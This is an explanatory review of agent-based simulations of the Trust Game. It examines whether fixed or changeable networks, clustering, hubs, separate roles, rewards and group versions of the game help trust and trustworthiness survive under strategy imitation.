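# Static and dynamic networks and cooperation in the Trust Game: evidence from agent-based models

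## What is the Trust Game, and how could a network protect cooperators?

The Trust Game is a two-person game that economists, psychologists and sociologists use to study trust between people who have no contract to protect them. One player, the trustor, receives some money and decides how much of it to send to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. Trust means investing as trustor, and trustworthiness means returning a fair share as trustee. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced this version of the game, which many economists still call the investment game, in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

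Researchers have since moved the game from the laboratory to agent-based models, simulations in which many agents follow stated rules. The agents play the Trust Game repeatedly, and the modeller compares the success of cooperators, who tend to invest and to return, with that of defectors, who keep what they receive. The simplest models let any agent meet any other. People deal mostly with relatives, colleagues and regular customers, so many modellers place their agents on a network, whose links determine who plays with whom. They disagree about whether the links help cooperators, partly because they allow agents to do different things on the network and partly because they define help differently.

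### One round, step by step

Suppose the trustor starts with 10 and the trustee with nothing. The trustor sends 6 and keeps 4. The experimenter triples the 6, so the trustee now holds 18. If the trustee returns 9, the trustor ends with 13 and the trustee with 9. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustor ends with 4 and the trustee with 18. Either way, the two players together hold 22, compared with 10 if the trustor had sent nothing. The trustee's decision affects only how the 22 is divided.

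In *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (Kumar, Capraro and Perc, 2020), the trustor starts with 1 and sends a share *x*, and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum. The trustor ends with 1 − *x* + 3*xr* and the trustee with 3*x*(1 − *r*), so the trustor profits from investing only if *r* exceeds one third. In the original experiment the trustee also had an endowment, but many later experimenters dropped it, which doesn't change the incentives.

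The usual argument for why a selfish trustor would not invest is backward induction, which starts from the last move. A trustee who holds 18 loses one unit for every unit returned, and there is no later round in which generosity could be rewarded. A trustee who cares only about money therefore returns nothing, whatever the size of the investment. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, because sending 6 would leave only 4 and sending any amount would leave less than 10. The players finish with 10 and 0, although both would have preferred 13 and 9.

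The Trust Game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to help each other. Much of the theory of cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust Game, however, players move in turn and only the trustor takes a risk. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, chose it partly for this reason. A player learns from each exchange what kind of partner it has, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a player has to act without knowing what the other will do.

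### What people do in the laboratory

People do not play as backward induction predicts. Berg and colleagues kept the players anonymous, even to the experimenters, and had each pair play only once, so players had no reputation to build and no punishment to fear. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook entry on the experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16 out of $10. Of the 28 trustees who received an investment of more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing and another 12 gave back more than the trustor had sent. On average, trustors lost about 50 cents.

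A second group of players first read a summary of what those 32 pairs had done. They sent only slightly more, $5.36, but got back $6.46, a gain of $1.10. The difference in returns was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence that learning how a group behaves can change its members' behavior.

Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) collected 162 replications of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. An earlier version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 replications from 29 countries. In that sample, trustors invested an average of 51 percent of their endowment, and trustees returned an average of 37 percent of the money available to return. When the experimenter triples the investment, a trustor needs a third back to break even, so trusting a stranger was slightly profitable on average. Average investments in single replications ranged from 9 to 89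 percent, and Johnson and Mislin attributed a third or more of this variation to details of the procedure, such as the size of the stakes.

Larger and more representative samples produce similar results. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, had 7,236 people in six rich countries play online. Trustors sent 60 percent and trustees returned 34 percent, this time of a sum that included their own endowment. A modeller therefore has to explain both why trust does not collapse, although the theory predicts that it will, and why it stays so modest.

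### Who meets whom

The simulations start from a population rather than a pair, so the modeller must first decide who can meet whom. In a well-mixed population, any agent is equally likely to meet any other. On a network, an agent meets mainly or only its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. An agent's degree is its number of links.

Modellers use a few standard network shapes. In a lattice, agents sit on a regular grid and all have the same degree, which is four on a square lattice that wraps around at its borders. A random network links pairs of agents at random, so degrees vary a little around the average and an agent's neighbours are seldom linked to one another. A small-world network starts from a regular pattern of local links and replaces a few of them with links to distant agents. Most neighbours are still linked to one another, but a short chain of links now connects almost any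 two agents. In a scale-free network, a few agents have very many links and most have few. Such a network can arise when newcomers prefer to link to agents who already have many links. Kumar and colleagues compared lattices, random networks and scale-free networks with a well-mixed population, using 500 agents and an average degree of about 10 for the random and scale-free networks.

Any of these shapes can serve as a static network, whose links stay the same for the whole simulation. In a dynamic network, agents can cut links and form new ones during the simulation. Modellers call replacing one link with another rewiring. Majewski and Giardini ran the Trust Game in a well-mixed population, on a static network and on a dynamic network. In the well-mixed population, trustors chose trustees at random. On the static network, a trustor picked a neighbour 95 percent of the time and an outsider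 otherwise. On the dynamic network, each agent could also drop the partner that had treated it worst and link to the agent with the best reputation after every round.

### How strategies spread

In many of these models, agents don't reason about the game. They follow a strategy and sometimes swap it for that of a more successful agent. Kumar and colleagues reduced the Trust Game to yes-or-no choices. As a trustor, an agent either invests a set amount or does not, and as a trustee, it either returns a set share or does not. This gives four strategies: invest and return, invest and keep, do not invest but return, and neither invest nor return.

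The computer then picks two agents at random, on a network two neighbours. Each plays several games, in a randomly drawn role each time, and adds up its earnings. The second agent copies the first agent's strategy with probability

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[(\Pi_2 - \Pi_1)/K]}$$

Here *w* is the probability that the second agent copies the first, Π₁ is the first agent's earnings, Π₂ is the second agent's earnings, and *K* sets the amount of noise. This is called the Fermi rule because the same curve appears in Fermi's work on the statistics of particles. If both agents earned the same, *w* is one half. Kumar and colleagues set *K* to 0.1, with the trustor's endowment as the unit of money. An agent then copies another that earned 0.1 more with a probability of 73 percent, one that earned 0.5 more with a probability of 99 percent, and one that earned 0.1 less with a probability of 27 percent.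 A very large *K* brings the probability close to one half whatever the agents earned, while a *K* near zero makes agents almost always copy a better earner and almost never a worse one.

When agents have different numbers of links, some models define Π as an agent's total payoff, and others divide that total by the agent's number of links. The choice matters because an agent with fifty links plays more games than an agent with five, so it tends to collect more in total even if it does worse in each game.

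An update rule like this one can determine whether trust survives even without a network. Towers, O'Neill and colleagues (2017), in *An N-player Trust game*, studied a large well-mixed population in which every player chooses to be a trustor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee, and the trustees share the total investment equally. When players imitated more successful players they met, trust died out, even from a start with 90 percent trustors and one untrustworthy trustee in a thousand. Trust persisted when players instead chose directly among all three strategies, favouring those with higher payoffs but making errors. With one setting of the noise, about 21 percent of the population ended up as trustors, 29 percent as trustworthy trustees and the other half as untrustworthy ones. That is less trust than random choice would produce, since it would split players into equal thirds.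 Trust in this version depended on players' errors and would vanish without them.

### Four ways a network could help

In the worked example, each agent is trustor half the time and trustee half the time. Cooperators send 6 and return 9, while defectors send and return nothing. Two cooperators earn 11 each on average, and two defectors earn 5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator averages 2 and the defector 14. If a share *p* of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, it earns 2 + 9*p* on average. If a share *q* of a defector's partners are cooperators, it earns 5 + 9*q*. In a well-mixed population *p* and *q* are practically equal, so defectors earn about 3 more than cooperators, however many cooperators there are. Cooperators earn more only when *p* − *q* is greater than 1/3.

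Clustering can open such a gap without any effort by the agents. When agents copy their neighbours, strategies spread along the links, so cooperators end up next to other cooperators. Theorists call this advantage network reciprocity. For plain cooperators and defectors, when earnings affect copying only slightly, they have shown that for cooperation to be favoured, the benefit of a cooperative act divided by its cost must exceed the average degree, which is the average number of neighbours per agent. In the worked example, cooperating costs an agent 3 per game on average and brings its partner 9, a ratio of 3. The ratio does not depend on how much trustees return, because a cooperator gets back in one role what it pays out in the other. It is below the four neighbours of a square lattice, which suggests that clustering alone may be too weak to protect cooperators. Trust did die out on lattices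 in simulations by Kumar and colleagues.

The simple condition also leaves out agents that invest but never return anything. Among cooperators, such an agent earns 15.5 on average, more than a full defector would, because it collects returns from trustworthy neighbours and keeps what they invest. A cluster of cooperators therefore has to resist these partial defectors as well as full defectors.

On a static network, the same two agents meet repeatedly, so a trustor who remembers that a trustee kept everything can stop investing in that trustee. Treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you is called direct reciprocity. For example, suppose a trustee receives 18 in each round from a trustor who will never invest again after a betrayal. Returning 9 each time leaves the trustee 9 per round for as long as the relationship lasts, while keeping everything brings 18 once. Returning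 half therefore earns the trustee more if the relationship is expected to last more than two rounds in total.

Real players do respond in this way. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, pooled 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants who met the same partner several times. The share that the partner returned was by far the strongest influence on how much investments changed between the first round and the last. In a network of fixed links, agents meet the same neighbours repeatedly, but they can respond to past behaviour only if the modeller gives them a memory. The agents in Kumar and colleagues' model have none and invest or refuse regardless of what a neighbour did before, so a static network can help cooperators only through clustering.

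Choice of partner requires a dynamic network, or some other way of refusing to play. Cooperators who can cut their links to defectors and look for better partners raise their own *p* and lower the defectors' *q*. They may also attract more partners and so play more games. Partner choice conflicts somewhat with repeated meetings, because every cut link ends a relationship that might have improved. Earlier modellers of the prisoner's dilemma had argued that lasting ties were enough to sustain cooperation. Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010), in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, concluded from simulations with changeable links that the ability to choose partners mattered more than the stability of the ties. The two mechanisms can also work together, if the threat of losing a good partner keeps a trustee honest.

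When information circulates, agents can learn about others they have never dealt with. What an agent knows of another from its own dealings is the other agent's image, and what it has learned from third parties is the other agent's reputation. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others. Suppose that all cooperators in the worked example refuse to invest in partners they know to be defectors. A defector surrounded by cooperators then earns 14 if none of them knows that it defects and 5 if all of them do. It earns less than the cooperators' 11 once more than a third of them know.

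Whether the news gets that far can depend on the network. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared forms of reciprocity in a prisoner's dilemma on networks. Direct reciprocity did best when agents had unlimited memory. When memory was limited or flawed, indirect reciprocity could support cooperation. It worked best when it relied on closed triads, groups of three agents all linked to one another, rather than on information from any source. The study does not involve trustors and trustees, so it is only indirect evidence for the Trust Game, but it suggests that links can affect cooperation by carrying news as well as by determining who plays with whom.

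### What counts as protection

Modellers measure cooperators' success in three ways. Kumar and colleagues let agents copy one another until the population settles, then report which strategies survive. Majewski and Giardini make each agent a permanent cooperator or defector and compare how rich the two types become. They subtract the defectors' average resources from the cooperators' and divide by the standard deviation of resources in the whole population, which lets them compare populations of different sizes. Boero and colleagues report how much agents invest and return on average. They started from a laboratory game in which 108 Italian students changed partners every round, investing an average of 3.48 of their 10 units and returning 2.79. An arrangement of links counts as an improvement if it raises these amounts.

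A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even in a small example. One such example uses the payoffs above and a well-mixed population, half cooperators and half defectors. In one version, the cooperators invest in everyone. In the other, they have reliable information and invest only in fellow cooperators.

| Average per game | Cooperators invest in everyone | Cooperators invest only in cooperators |
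|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 3 | 1.5 |
| Amount returned | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Cooperator's earnings | 6.5 | 8 |
| Defector's earnings | 9.5 | 5 |
| Earnings of all agents | 8 | 6.5 |

Caution lets cooperators do better than defectors instead of worse. But it also halves investment, which makes the population as a whole poorer, because every investment creates wealth, even when a defector keeps the proceeds. Majewski and Giardini found the same tension in their much more complex model, where cooperators could either beat the defectors or let total resources grow. A modeller would therefore judge the trusting population more successful by average investment, but the cautious one more successful by how cooperators fare against defectors.

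The amounts invested and returned also don't always reflect which agents survive copying. When nobody invests, an agent that would return a fair share earns exactly as much as one that would keep everything, so copying does not eliminate it. Trustworthy agents can then remain in the population without ever having anything to return. If trustors survive and trustworthy trustees do not, investment is high and returns are zero.

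Finally, agents of fixed type cannot die out. If they earn more on a dynamic network than in a well-mixed population, the links have helped them at that mix of types. If agents copied one another instead, the mix would change, and with it everyone's partners, so an early lead in earnings would not guarantee that cooperators take over or even survive.

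## Does a fixed network protect trust when agents play in pairs?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether clustering alone can protect trust, using agents that have no memory, hear no news about others and cannot change partners. Trust died out on almost every network they simulated, as it did in a well-mixed population. Later modellers have sustained trust on a fixed square lattice, but only after changing who copies whom.

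### Four strategies, and what became of them

Within a simulation, all trusting agents invest the same share *x* and all honest agents return the same share *r*. The table gives the earnings from one game, with the trustor's first.

| | Trustee returns | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | 1 − *x* + 3*rx*, 3*x*(1 − *r*) | 1 − *x*, 3*x* |
| Trustor does not trust | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Kumar and colleagues assigned the four strategies at random to 500 agents. Two agents played four games each before one could copy the other under the Fermi rule. They counted 500 of these comparisons as one step, so an agent had, on average, one chance per step to change its strategy. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps. They averaged 5,000 runs from different random starts, for 20 values of *x* and 20 values of *r*.

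In the well-mixed population, trust disappeared at every combination of *x* and *r*. With *x* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, where the trustor risks everything and an honest trustee splits the proceeds equally, both trusting strategies vanished after about 40 steps. About 85 percent of the remaining agents would have betrayed a trustor, and about 15 percent would have split the proceeds.

The 15 percent is left over from those first 40 steps. While some agents still trust, trustees who return money earn less than those who keep it, so returners become less common. Once no trustors remain, the two surviving strategies earn the same, and their shares change only by chance. In a single run, one of them usually reaches 100 percent eventually, but the average share of returners over many runs stays near its level when trust died out. That level is about half when *r* is close to zero and falls as *r* rises,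 because returners give up more money. It hardly depends on *x*, because every difference in earnings between the four strategies is proportional to *x*, so smaller stakes slow the loss of trustors and returners alike.

Two changes preserved a little trust at the same settings. With one "good samaritan" who always trusted and always returned, a small share of the other 499 agents kept trusting. Raising the noise, *K*, from 0.1 to 10 made agents copy one another with little regard to earnings. About 10 percent then trusted, though only about 1 percent both trusted and returned. As in the group game of Towers and colleagues, the trust that comes with noise depends on errors.

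Lattices made almost no difference. Kumar and colleagues tried hexagonal, square and triangular lattices, where agents have three, four and six neighbours respectively, and trust died out on all of them. At *x* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the final share of returners differed from the well-mixed result by only around 5 percent. In the few runs where two strategies survived, each formed clusters, but neither strategy involved trusting. Random networks gave the same result, whether or not agents divided their earnings by their number of links.

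### The exception

Trust survived only on scale-free networks, and there only when agents compared total earnings without dividing them by their number of links. It also needed a small investment. These are the approximate final shares for two settings with *x* = 0.1:

| Strategy | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts and returns | 2% | 15% |
| Trusts and betrays | 45% | 20% |
| Does not trust, would return | 5% | 25% |
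| Does not trust, would betray | 45% | just under 40% |

In the second column, more than a third of the agents trust, which is odd because investing loses money whoever the partner is. With *r* at 0.3, a trustor who sends 0.1 gets back only 0.09 even from an honest trustee.

The hubs, the few agents with very many links, are a likely explanation. An agent that never invests keeps its endowment of 1 in every game it plays as trustor. If it plays each neighbour once and is trustor half the time, a hub with 50 neighbours collects 25, and an agent with five neighbours collects 2.5. When *x* is 0.1, a hub that invests only in betrayers loses 2.5 of its 25. It is still far richer than its neighbours, so they almost always copy it, whatever its strategy. Each of the four strategies can therefore survive if a hub happened to start with it. When *x* is 1, a hub that invests in betrayers loses the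 whole 25, and its lead with it. Dividing each agent's payoff by its number of links removes the hubs' lead at any *x*, so the exception disappears.

Hubs matter in other games too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, showed that a single cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is more likely to take over a population if it has more neighbours. Networks with very unequal degrees can also greatly improve cooperators' survival when earnings strongly affect copying, a result that *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* takes as its starting point. In the Trust Game, hubs seem to protect whatever strategy they have, and trust benefits only when the stakes are too low for it to matter much.

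### Returning money is a pure transfer

Networks help in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Trust Game, and Kumar and colleagues thought this was probably because the Trust Game is asymmetric. The payoff table gives a more specific reason.

Take two agents who both trust and both return, and who are trustor equally often. Each earns 1 − *x* + 3*rx* as trustor and 3*x*(1 − *r*) as trustee. The average is

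$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x + 3rx) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,3x(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + x$$

Two agents who both trust and both betray each earn 1 − *x* as trustor and 3*x* as trustee, which again averages ½ + *x*. The return share doesn't affect this average when both agents return the same share, because each receives as trustor what it pays back as trustee. If a returner meets a betrayer, the returner averages ½ + *x* − 3*rx*/2 and the betrayer ½ + *x* + 3*rx*/2, so 3*rx*/2 moves from the returner to the betrayer and their total stays the same.

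With *x* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, an agent with the strategy on the left earns these averages against each type of partner:

| | Trusts, returns | Trusts, betrays | No trust, would return | No trust, would betray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts, returns | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Trusts, betrays | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| No trust, would return | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No trust, would betray | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

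Network reciprocity works in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperators inside a cluster earn more than defectors inside a cluster, which makes up for the cooperators' losses at the border. In the trust game, agents who trust and return (returners) have no such advantage over agents who trust and betray (betrayers), since agents deep inside either kind of cluster earn 1.5. On a square lattice with a straight border, each border agent has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other. A returner there averages about 1.31 and the betrayer opposite about 1.69. If the two compare these averages with *K* at 0.1, the returner copies the betrayer with a probability of about 98 percent, and the betrayer copies the returner with a probability of about 2 percent.

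The same arithmetic explains why hubs do not favour honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hub that defects turns its neighbours into defectors and so loses the cooperation it profited from. In the Trust Game, the neighbours of a hub that trusts and betrays come to do the same, but they still invest, so the hub earns as much per game as it would among honest agents.

### Trust as a gift

Returning therefore gets no help from clustering, but trusting might, because an investment creates wealth. When an agent that trusts but never returns plays a full defector, which does neither, it loses *x*/2 per game on average, since it is trustor half the time, and its partner gains 3*x*/2, three times as much. An agent that trusts and returns does no better against full defectors, because they never invest and so it never has anything to return.

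Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived the rule that the benefit of such a gift divided by its cost must exceed the degree. A ratio of 3 fails not only on the square lattice but also on the triangular one, and on the hexagonal one, where it merely equals the degree. It meets the condition on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours. In a finite population the hurdle is slightly higher. A condition in *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) implies that, if all *N* agents have *k* equally important neighbours, the ratio must exceed

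$$\frac{N - 2}{N/k - 2}$$

With 500 agents, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 2.01 on a ring, 3.02 with three neighbours, 4.05 with four and 10.4 with ten. A return's benefit only equals its cost, so its ratio is 1, which is too low for any number of neighbours.

The random and scale-free networks have an average degree close to 10. Whether the average can stand in for the degree depends on how much degrees vary between agents. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold on large networks with unequal degrees is close to the average degree if all agents update equally often. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, warn that the substitution seems to hold only if degrees do not vary too much. On a star, where all the other agents are linked only to one central agent, the average degree is just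 under 2, but the network gives cooperators no advantage.

The rule also assumes death-birth updating, in which a randomly chosen agent replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, and neighbours that earn more are more likely to be copied. Kumar and colleagues' agents instead compare themselves with one neighbour and may keep their own strategy. This changes who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, the rivals are neighbours of the agent that is changing and are usually two links apart. A cooperator's gifts go to its direct neighbours, so they mostly do not enrich its rivals. When agents compare themselves with a neighbour, a cooperator's rival is a direct neighbour that has received one of its gifts.

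Other update rules make cooperation harder. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives thresholds for networks in which everyone has the same degree. If the agent that is changing also counts its own strategy among the candidates, the ratio must exceed the degree plus two, which rules out even the ring. If agents are chosen to spread their strategy according to their earnings and then replace a random neighbour's, defection always wins. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) covers comparisons between two neighbours in a game whose benefit can change with the players' behaviour. Cooperators' success depended on the difference between the two possible benefits, not on the size of either. That difference is zero in a game that never changes, so a larger multiplier would not help.

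All these rules assume that earnings influence copying only weakly. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, *K* was 0.1 and the investment was 1, so earnings influenced copying strongly, and the rules cannot prove that trust had to die out. They do show that the ratio of 3 was a poor starting point on every network simulated.

Tarnita (2015), in *Fairness and Trust in Structured Populations*, analysed the whole game under the same assumption of weak influence. Her agents can send any share *x* and return any share *r*, and now and then one of them switches to a random strategy. If such switches are rare and investments triple, a strategy becomes more common than average when

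$$x(2\sigma - 1) - 3r + 2 - \sigma > 0$$

Here *σ* measures how much more an encounter between like agents counts than one between unlike agents. It is 1 in a large well-mixed population and 5/3 on a large square lattice under death-birth updating. The network changes the reward for investing but not the cost of returning, because *σ* does not appear next to *r*. The most common strategy is always to invest everything and return nothing.

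The square lattice helps honest agents. In a well-mixed population, among agents that invest everything, those that return up to two thirds are more common than average. The lattice raises that limit to eight ninths. It also lowers the multiplier at which trusting becomes the best choice from 2 to 1.6.

These results look more favorable to trust than the simulations, for two reasons. Tarnita compares all possible strategies, so the average trustee returns half, and investing is profitable even in a well-mixed population once the multiplier exceeds 2. And when earnings matter so little, the winning strategy is only slightly more common than the others. Trustworthiness could be part of the winning strategy only when trustors sometimes knew a trustee's reputation.

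### Separate roles on a lattice

In Tarnita's model, as in Kumar and colleagues', every agent plays both roles. She pointed out that nobody had worked out the theory for networks on which trustors and trustees are separate populations. Simulations have since covered one such case. In *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected to strategies that bundle the two roles together. Under such strategies, an agent that copies a neighbour because the neighbour invests well also copies how that neighbour behaves as trustee, and they saw no reason why behaviour in the two roles should change together.

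They therefore gave each agent one permanent role and arranged the roles like the colours of a chessboard. A trustor's four direct neighbours are all trustees, and it plays with all of them. Its four diagonal neighbours are trustors, and it copies only from them. The reverse holds for trustees. Agents compare average earnings, again with a noise of 0.1. So a trustee that returns money gives it to trustors, who are not its rivals.

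Trust survived on this lattice, provided that trustees returned a moderate share. The outcomes for a tripled investment of 1 were:

| Return share *r* | Investor earns from a returner | Returner keeps | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | dies out |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | survives |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | dies out |

With a multiplier of *u*, an investor breaks even at a return share of 1/*u*, and trust needed a share above that. At a multiplier of 3 and a return share of 0.2, for example, an honest trustee returns only 0.6 to a trustor that could have kept 1. Investors were most common just above the break-even share, at about 0.36 for a multiplier of 3, 0.2 for 6 and 0.105 for 12. Larger investments helped trust, whereas in the exception Kumar and colleagues found, trust survived only when investments were small.

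Trust spreads in two stages. Where trustors invest, an honest trustee earns 3(1 − *r*) from each of them, while a dishonest trustee surrounded by trustors who have stopped investing earns nothing. First, at the border between two such areas, the dishonest trustee copies a higher-earning honest one diagonally across from it, so honesty enters the distrustful area. Then the trustors there, who now have honest trustees beside them, copy nearby investors who earn more. Meanwhile, dishonest trustees spread wherever trustors invest, and trustors stop investing where dishonest trustees have spread. At a return share of 0.4 these movements balance, and all four types persist. At 0.6 an honest trustee keeps too little for honesty to spread into distrustful areas first.

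*Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the upper limit for the same lattice. An investor with three honest trustees and one dishonest one earns 9*r*/4 on average, compared with 1 for not investing. If *r* is below 4/9, investing is the worse choice, so the investor soon stops and the dishonest trustee loses its income. If *r* is above 4/9, investing still pays better despite the betrayal. The investor continues, the dishonest trustee keeps its income, and the other trustees copy it. Trust without rewards survived only between return shares of 1/3 and 4/9.

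Johnson and Mislin found that real trustees return 37 percent on average, which falls inside this range. The match may be a coincidence, since real trustees return very different shares and the model's honest trustees all return the same one.

Separate roles are not enough to sustain trust without a lattice. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of a well-mixed population with separate roles, the share of honest trustees can only fall as long as anyone invests, and trust collapses. Whether a lattice is enough without separate roles is less certain. Trust died out on Kumar and colleagues' lattices, even though their grid of values included return shares between 1/3 and 4/9. But the square lattice they pictured had only 1,600 agents, while Wang and colleagues used 90,000 or 360,000 in their main simulations and usually started them from four large blocks, to avoid losing a strategy by chance early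 on. In a run with 360,000 agents and a random start, trust first declined and then recovered. In a small population, trust might have died out during the decline. Since the two studies differed in role separation, population size and starting pattern, comparing them does not show how much each contributed.

### When trustors pay for honesty

Zhang and colleagues used this lattice, with 90,000 agents, to ask whether rewards could extend trust to higher return shares. They added a third kind of trustor, which invests and also pays an extra cost to reward honest trustees. It pays this cost even when the trustee is dishonest and receives no reward. Returning costs the trustee 3*r*, so a trustee paired with this kind of trustor earns more by being honest once the reward exceeds 3*r*.

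Rewards could sustain trust well above 4/9. At a return share of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1, a reward of 2, just above the 1.8 that trustees give up by being honest, led every trustor to invest and offer rewards, and honesty among trustees peaked. Larger rewards worked less well. At a reward of 6, most of the trustors' gains went to those who invested without offering rewards, and only about 63 percent of trustees were honest. At still larger rewards, some trustors stopped investing.

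The cause is free riding. A plain investor facing the same trustees always earns more than a rewarder, because it doesn't pay for rewards. Large rewards produce many honest trustees, and plain investors spread by profiting from them. Without the rewards, the trustees turn dishonest again and some trustors stop investing.

This also makes cheap rewards less effective than costly ones. At a return share of 0.5, trust disappeared if the cost exceeded 0.5, since a rewarder would then earn less than a trustor that kept its money. But rewarders were most common at a cost just below that limit. When rewards cost more, plain investors replace rewarders faster, but the trustees around those investors also become dishonest faster and drive the investors out. Rewarders then compete only with trustors that do not invest, and they outcompete them.

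The model's assumptions make rewards very efficient, because a trustor can give up 0.1 to raise its trustee's payoff by 2, twenty times as much. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a kind word, but a cash bonus could not multiply value this way. Even so, rewards had no effect on the collapse of trust in a well-mixed population, so the lattice was essential here too.

### Local play and local copying

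Guinot Saporta (2018), in *Coevolution of risk aversion, trust and trustworthiness*, earlier used the same chessboard arrangement, with 5,000 trustors and 5,000 trustees, and varied whether agents copied nearby or distant agents. Both players get 10 if the trustor does not trust. If it does, each gets 20 when the trustee returns, but the trustor gets 5 and the trustee 30 when the trustee keeps everything. Returning lowers the trustee's payoff by 10 and raises the trustor's by 15. Unlike in Kumar and colleagues' model, returning is therefore not a pure transfer, and the payoffs are more favorable to honesty.

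Besides copying, each trustor knows how many of its four trustees return money and invests if the gamble is worth it, given its own attitude to risk. A trustor indifferent to risk needs at least a third of its trustees to be honest, which means at least two of the four. A trustor that dislikes risk also needs at least two. Only a trustor that likes risk considerably will invest when just one of the four is honest.

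The share of trustees who ended up honest depended on these attitudes. In one set of simulations, the trustors' attitudes moved around the lattice but did not evolve, while trustees copied more successful trustees nearby. When attitudes ranged from very cautious to very bold, between 9 and 20 percent of trustees ended up honest, whether 1 or 31 of every 32 had been honest at the start. The share was 25 to 40 percent when all trustors liked risk moderately, and about 80 percent when none of them liked risk. Bold trustors keep investing where three out of four trustees are dishonest, which keeps dishonesty profitable. Cautious trustors withdraw, much as investors do on Wang and colleagues' lattice when the return share is below 4/9.

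Guinot Saporta then let trustors copy one another's attitudes as well. When agents could copy only their neighbours, some populations ended with all trustees honest and others with about half, and those that started with more honest trustees ended with more. When agents still played with their neighbours but could copy anyone of their own role in the whole population, honest trustees died out, even if half of the trustees were honest at the start and no trustor liked risk. Random changes of strategy kept some honest trustees in the population, but their numbers swung widely. Playing with neighbours was therefore not enough to sustain honesty, and agents had to learn from neighbours too. However, these trustors know how their trustees behave, so the 80 percent depends on that information as well as on the lattice.

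## Why do other models find that trust survives on fixed networks?

Trust survives on fixed networks in several models where agents play in groups. One of these models uses the same copying rule and noise as Kumar and colleagues' model, and similar networks, so the rule and the network cannot explain the disagreement by themselves. The main difference is in the payoffs. In Kumar and colleagues' game, returning money only transfers it, but in the group models an honest trustee creates wealth that a dishonest one does not. Letting agents change roles or use different copying rules also affects the outcome, mostly when betrayal pays well.

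### A trust game for groups

Most of these models build on a game that Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2016) introduced in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, and that Towers and colleagues later studied. Abbass and colleagues thought the usual two-player games were incomplete dilemmas. In one of them, both players receive $5 if the trustor refuses to invest. If the trustor invests, an honest trustee leaves the trustor with $10 and keeps $15, while a dishonest one leaves nothing and keeps $25. Both outcomes total $25, so only the trustor's choice affects the pair's total. They wanted a game in which betrayal also makes the group poorer.

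Each of the *N* players chooses one of three strategies in advance: trustor, trustworthy trustee or untrustworthy trustee. Every trustor invests one unit and cannot hold it back. All trustees, honest or not, receive equal shares of the total. A trustworthy trustee multiplies its share by a number *R*<sub>T</sub>, keeps that amount and pays the same amount again to the trustors. An untrustworthy trustee multiplies its share by a larger number *R*<sub>U</sub> and keeps everything. With *n*<sub>I</sub> trustors, *n*<sub>T</sub> trustworthy trustees and *n*<sub>U</sub> untrustworthy ones, each player's net earnings are:

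| Strategy | Net earnings |
|---|---|
| Trustor | *R*<sub>T</sub> × *n*<sub>T</sub>/(*n*<sub>T</sub> + *n*<sub>U</sub>) − 1 |
| Trustworthy trustee | *R*<sub>T</sub> × *n*<sub>I</sub>/(*n*<sub>T</sub> + *n*<sub>U</sub>) |
| Untrustworthy trustee | *R*<sub>U</sub> × *n*<sub>I</sub>/(*n*<sub>T</sub> + *n*<sub>U</sub>) |

The multipliers must satisfy 1 < *R*<sub>T</sub> < *R*<sub>U</sub> < 2*R*<sub>T</sub>, so betrayal earns the trustee more but honesty produces more in total. With four trustors, one trustee, *R*<sub>T</sub> = 6 and *R*<sub>U</sub> = 8, an honest trustee gains 24 and each trustor gains 5, for a total of 44. A dishonest trustee gains 32 and each trustor loses 1, for a total of 28.

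A trustor's earnings depend only on the fraction of trustees who are trustworthy. Ten trustors can share one trustworthy trustee and still gain 5 each. The group is therefore richest when one player is a trustworthy trustee and all the others are trustors.

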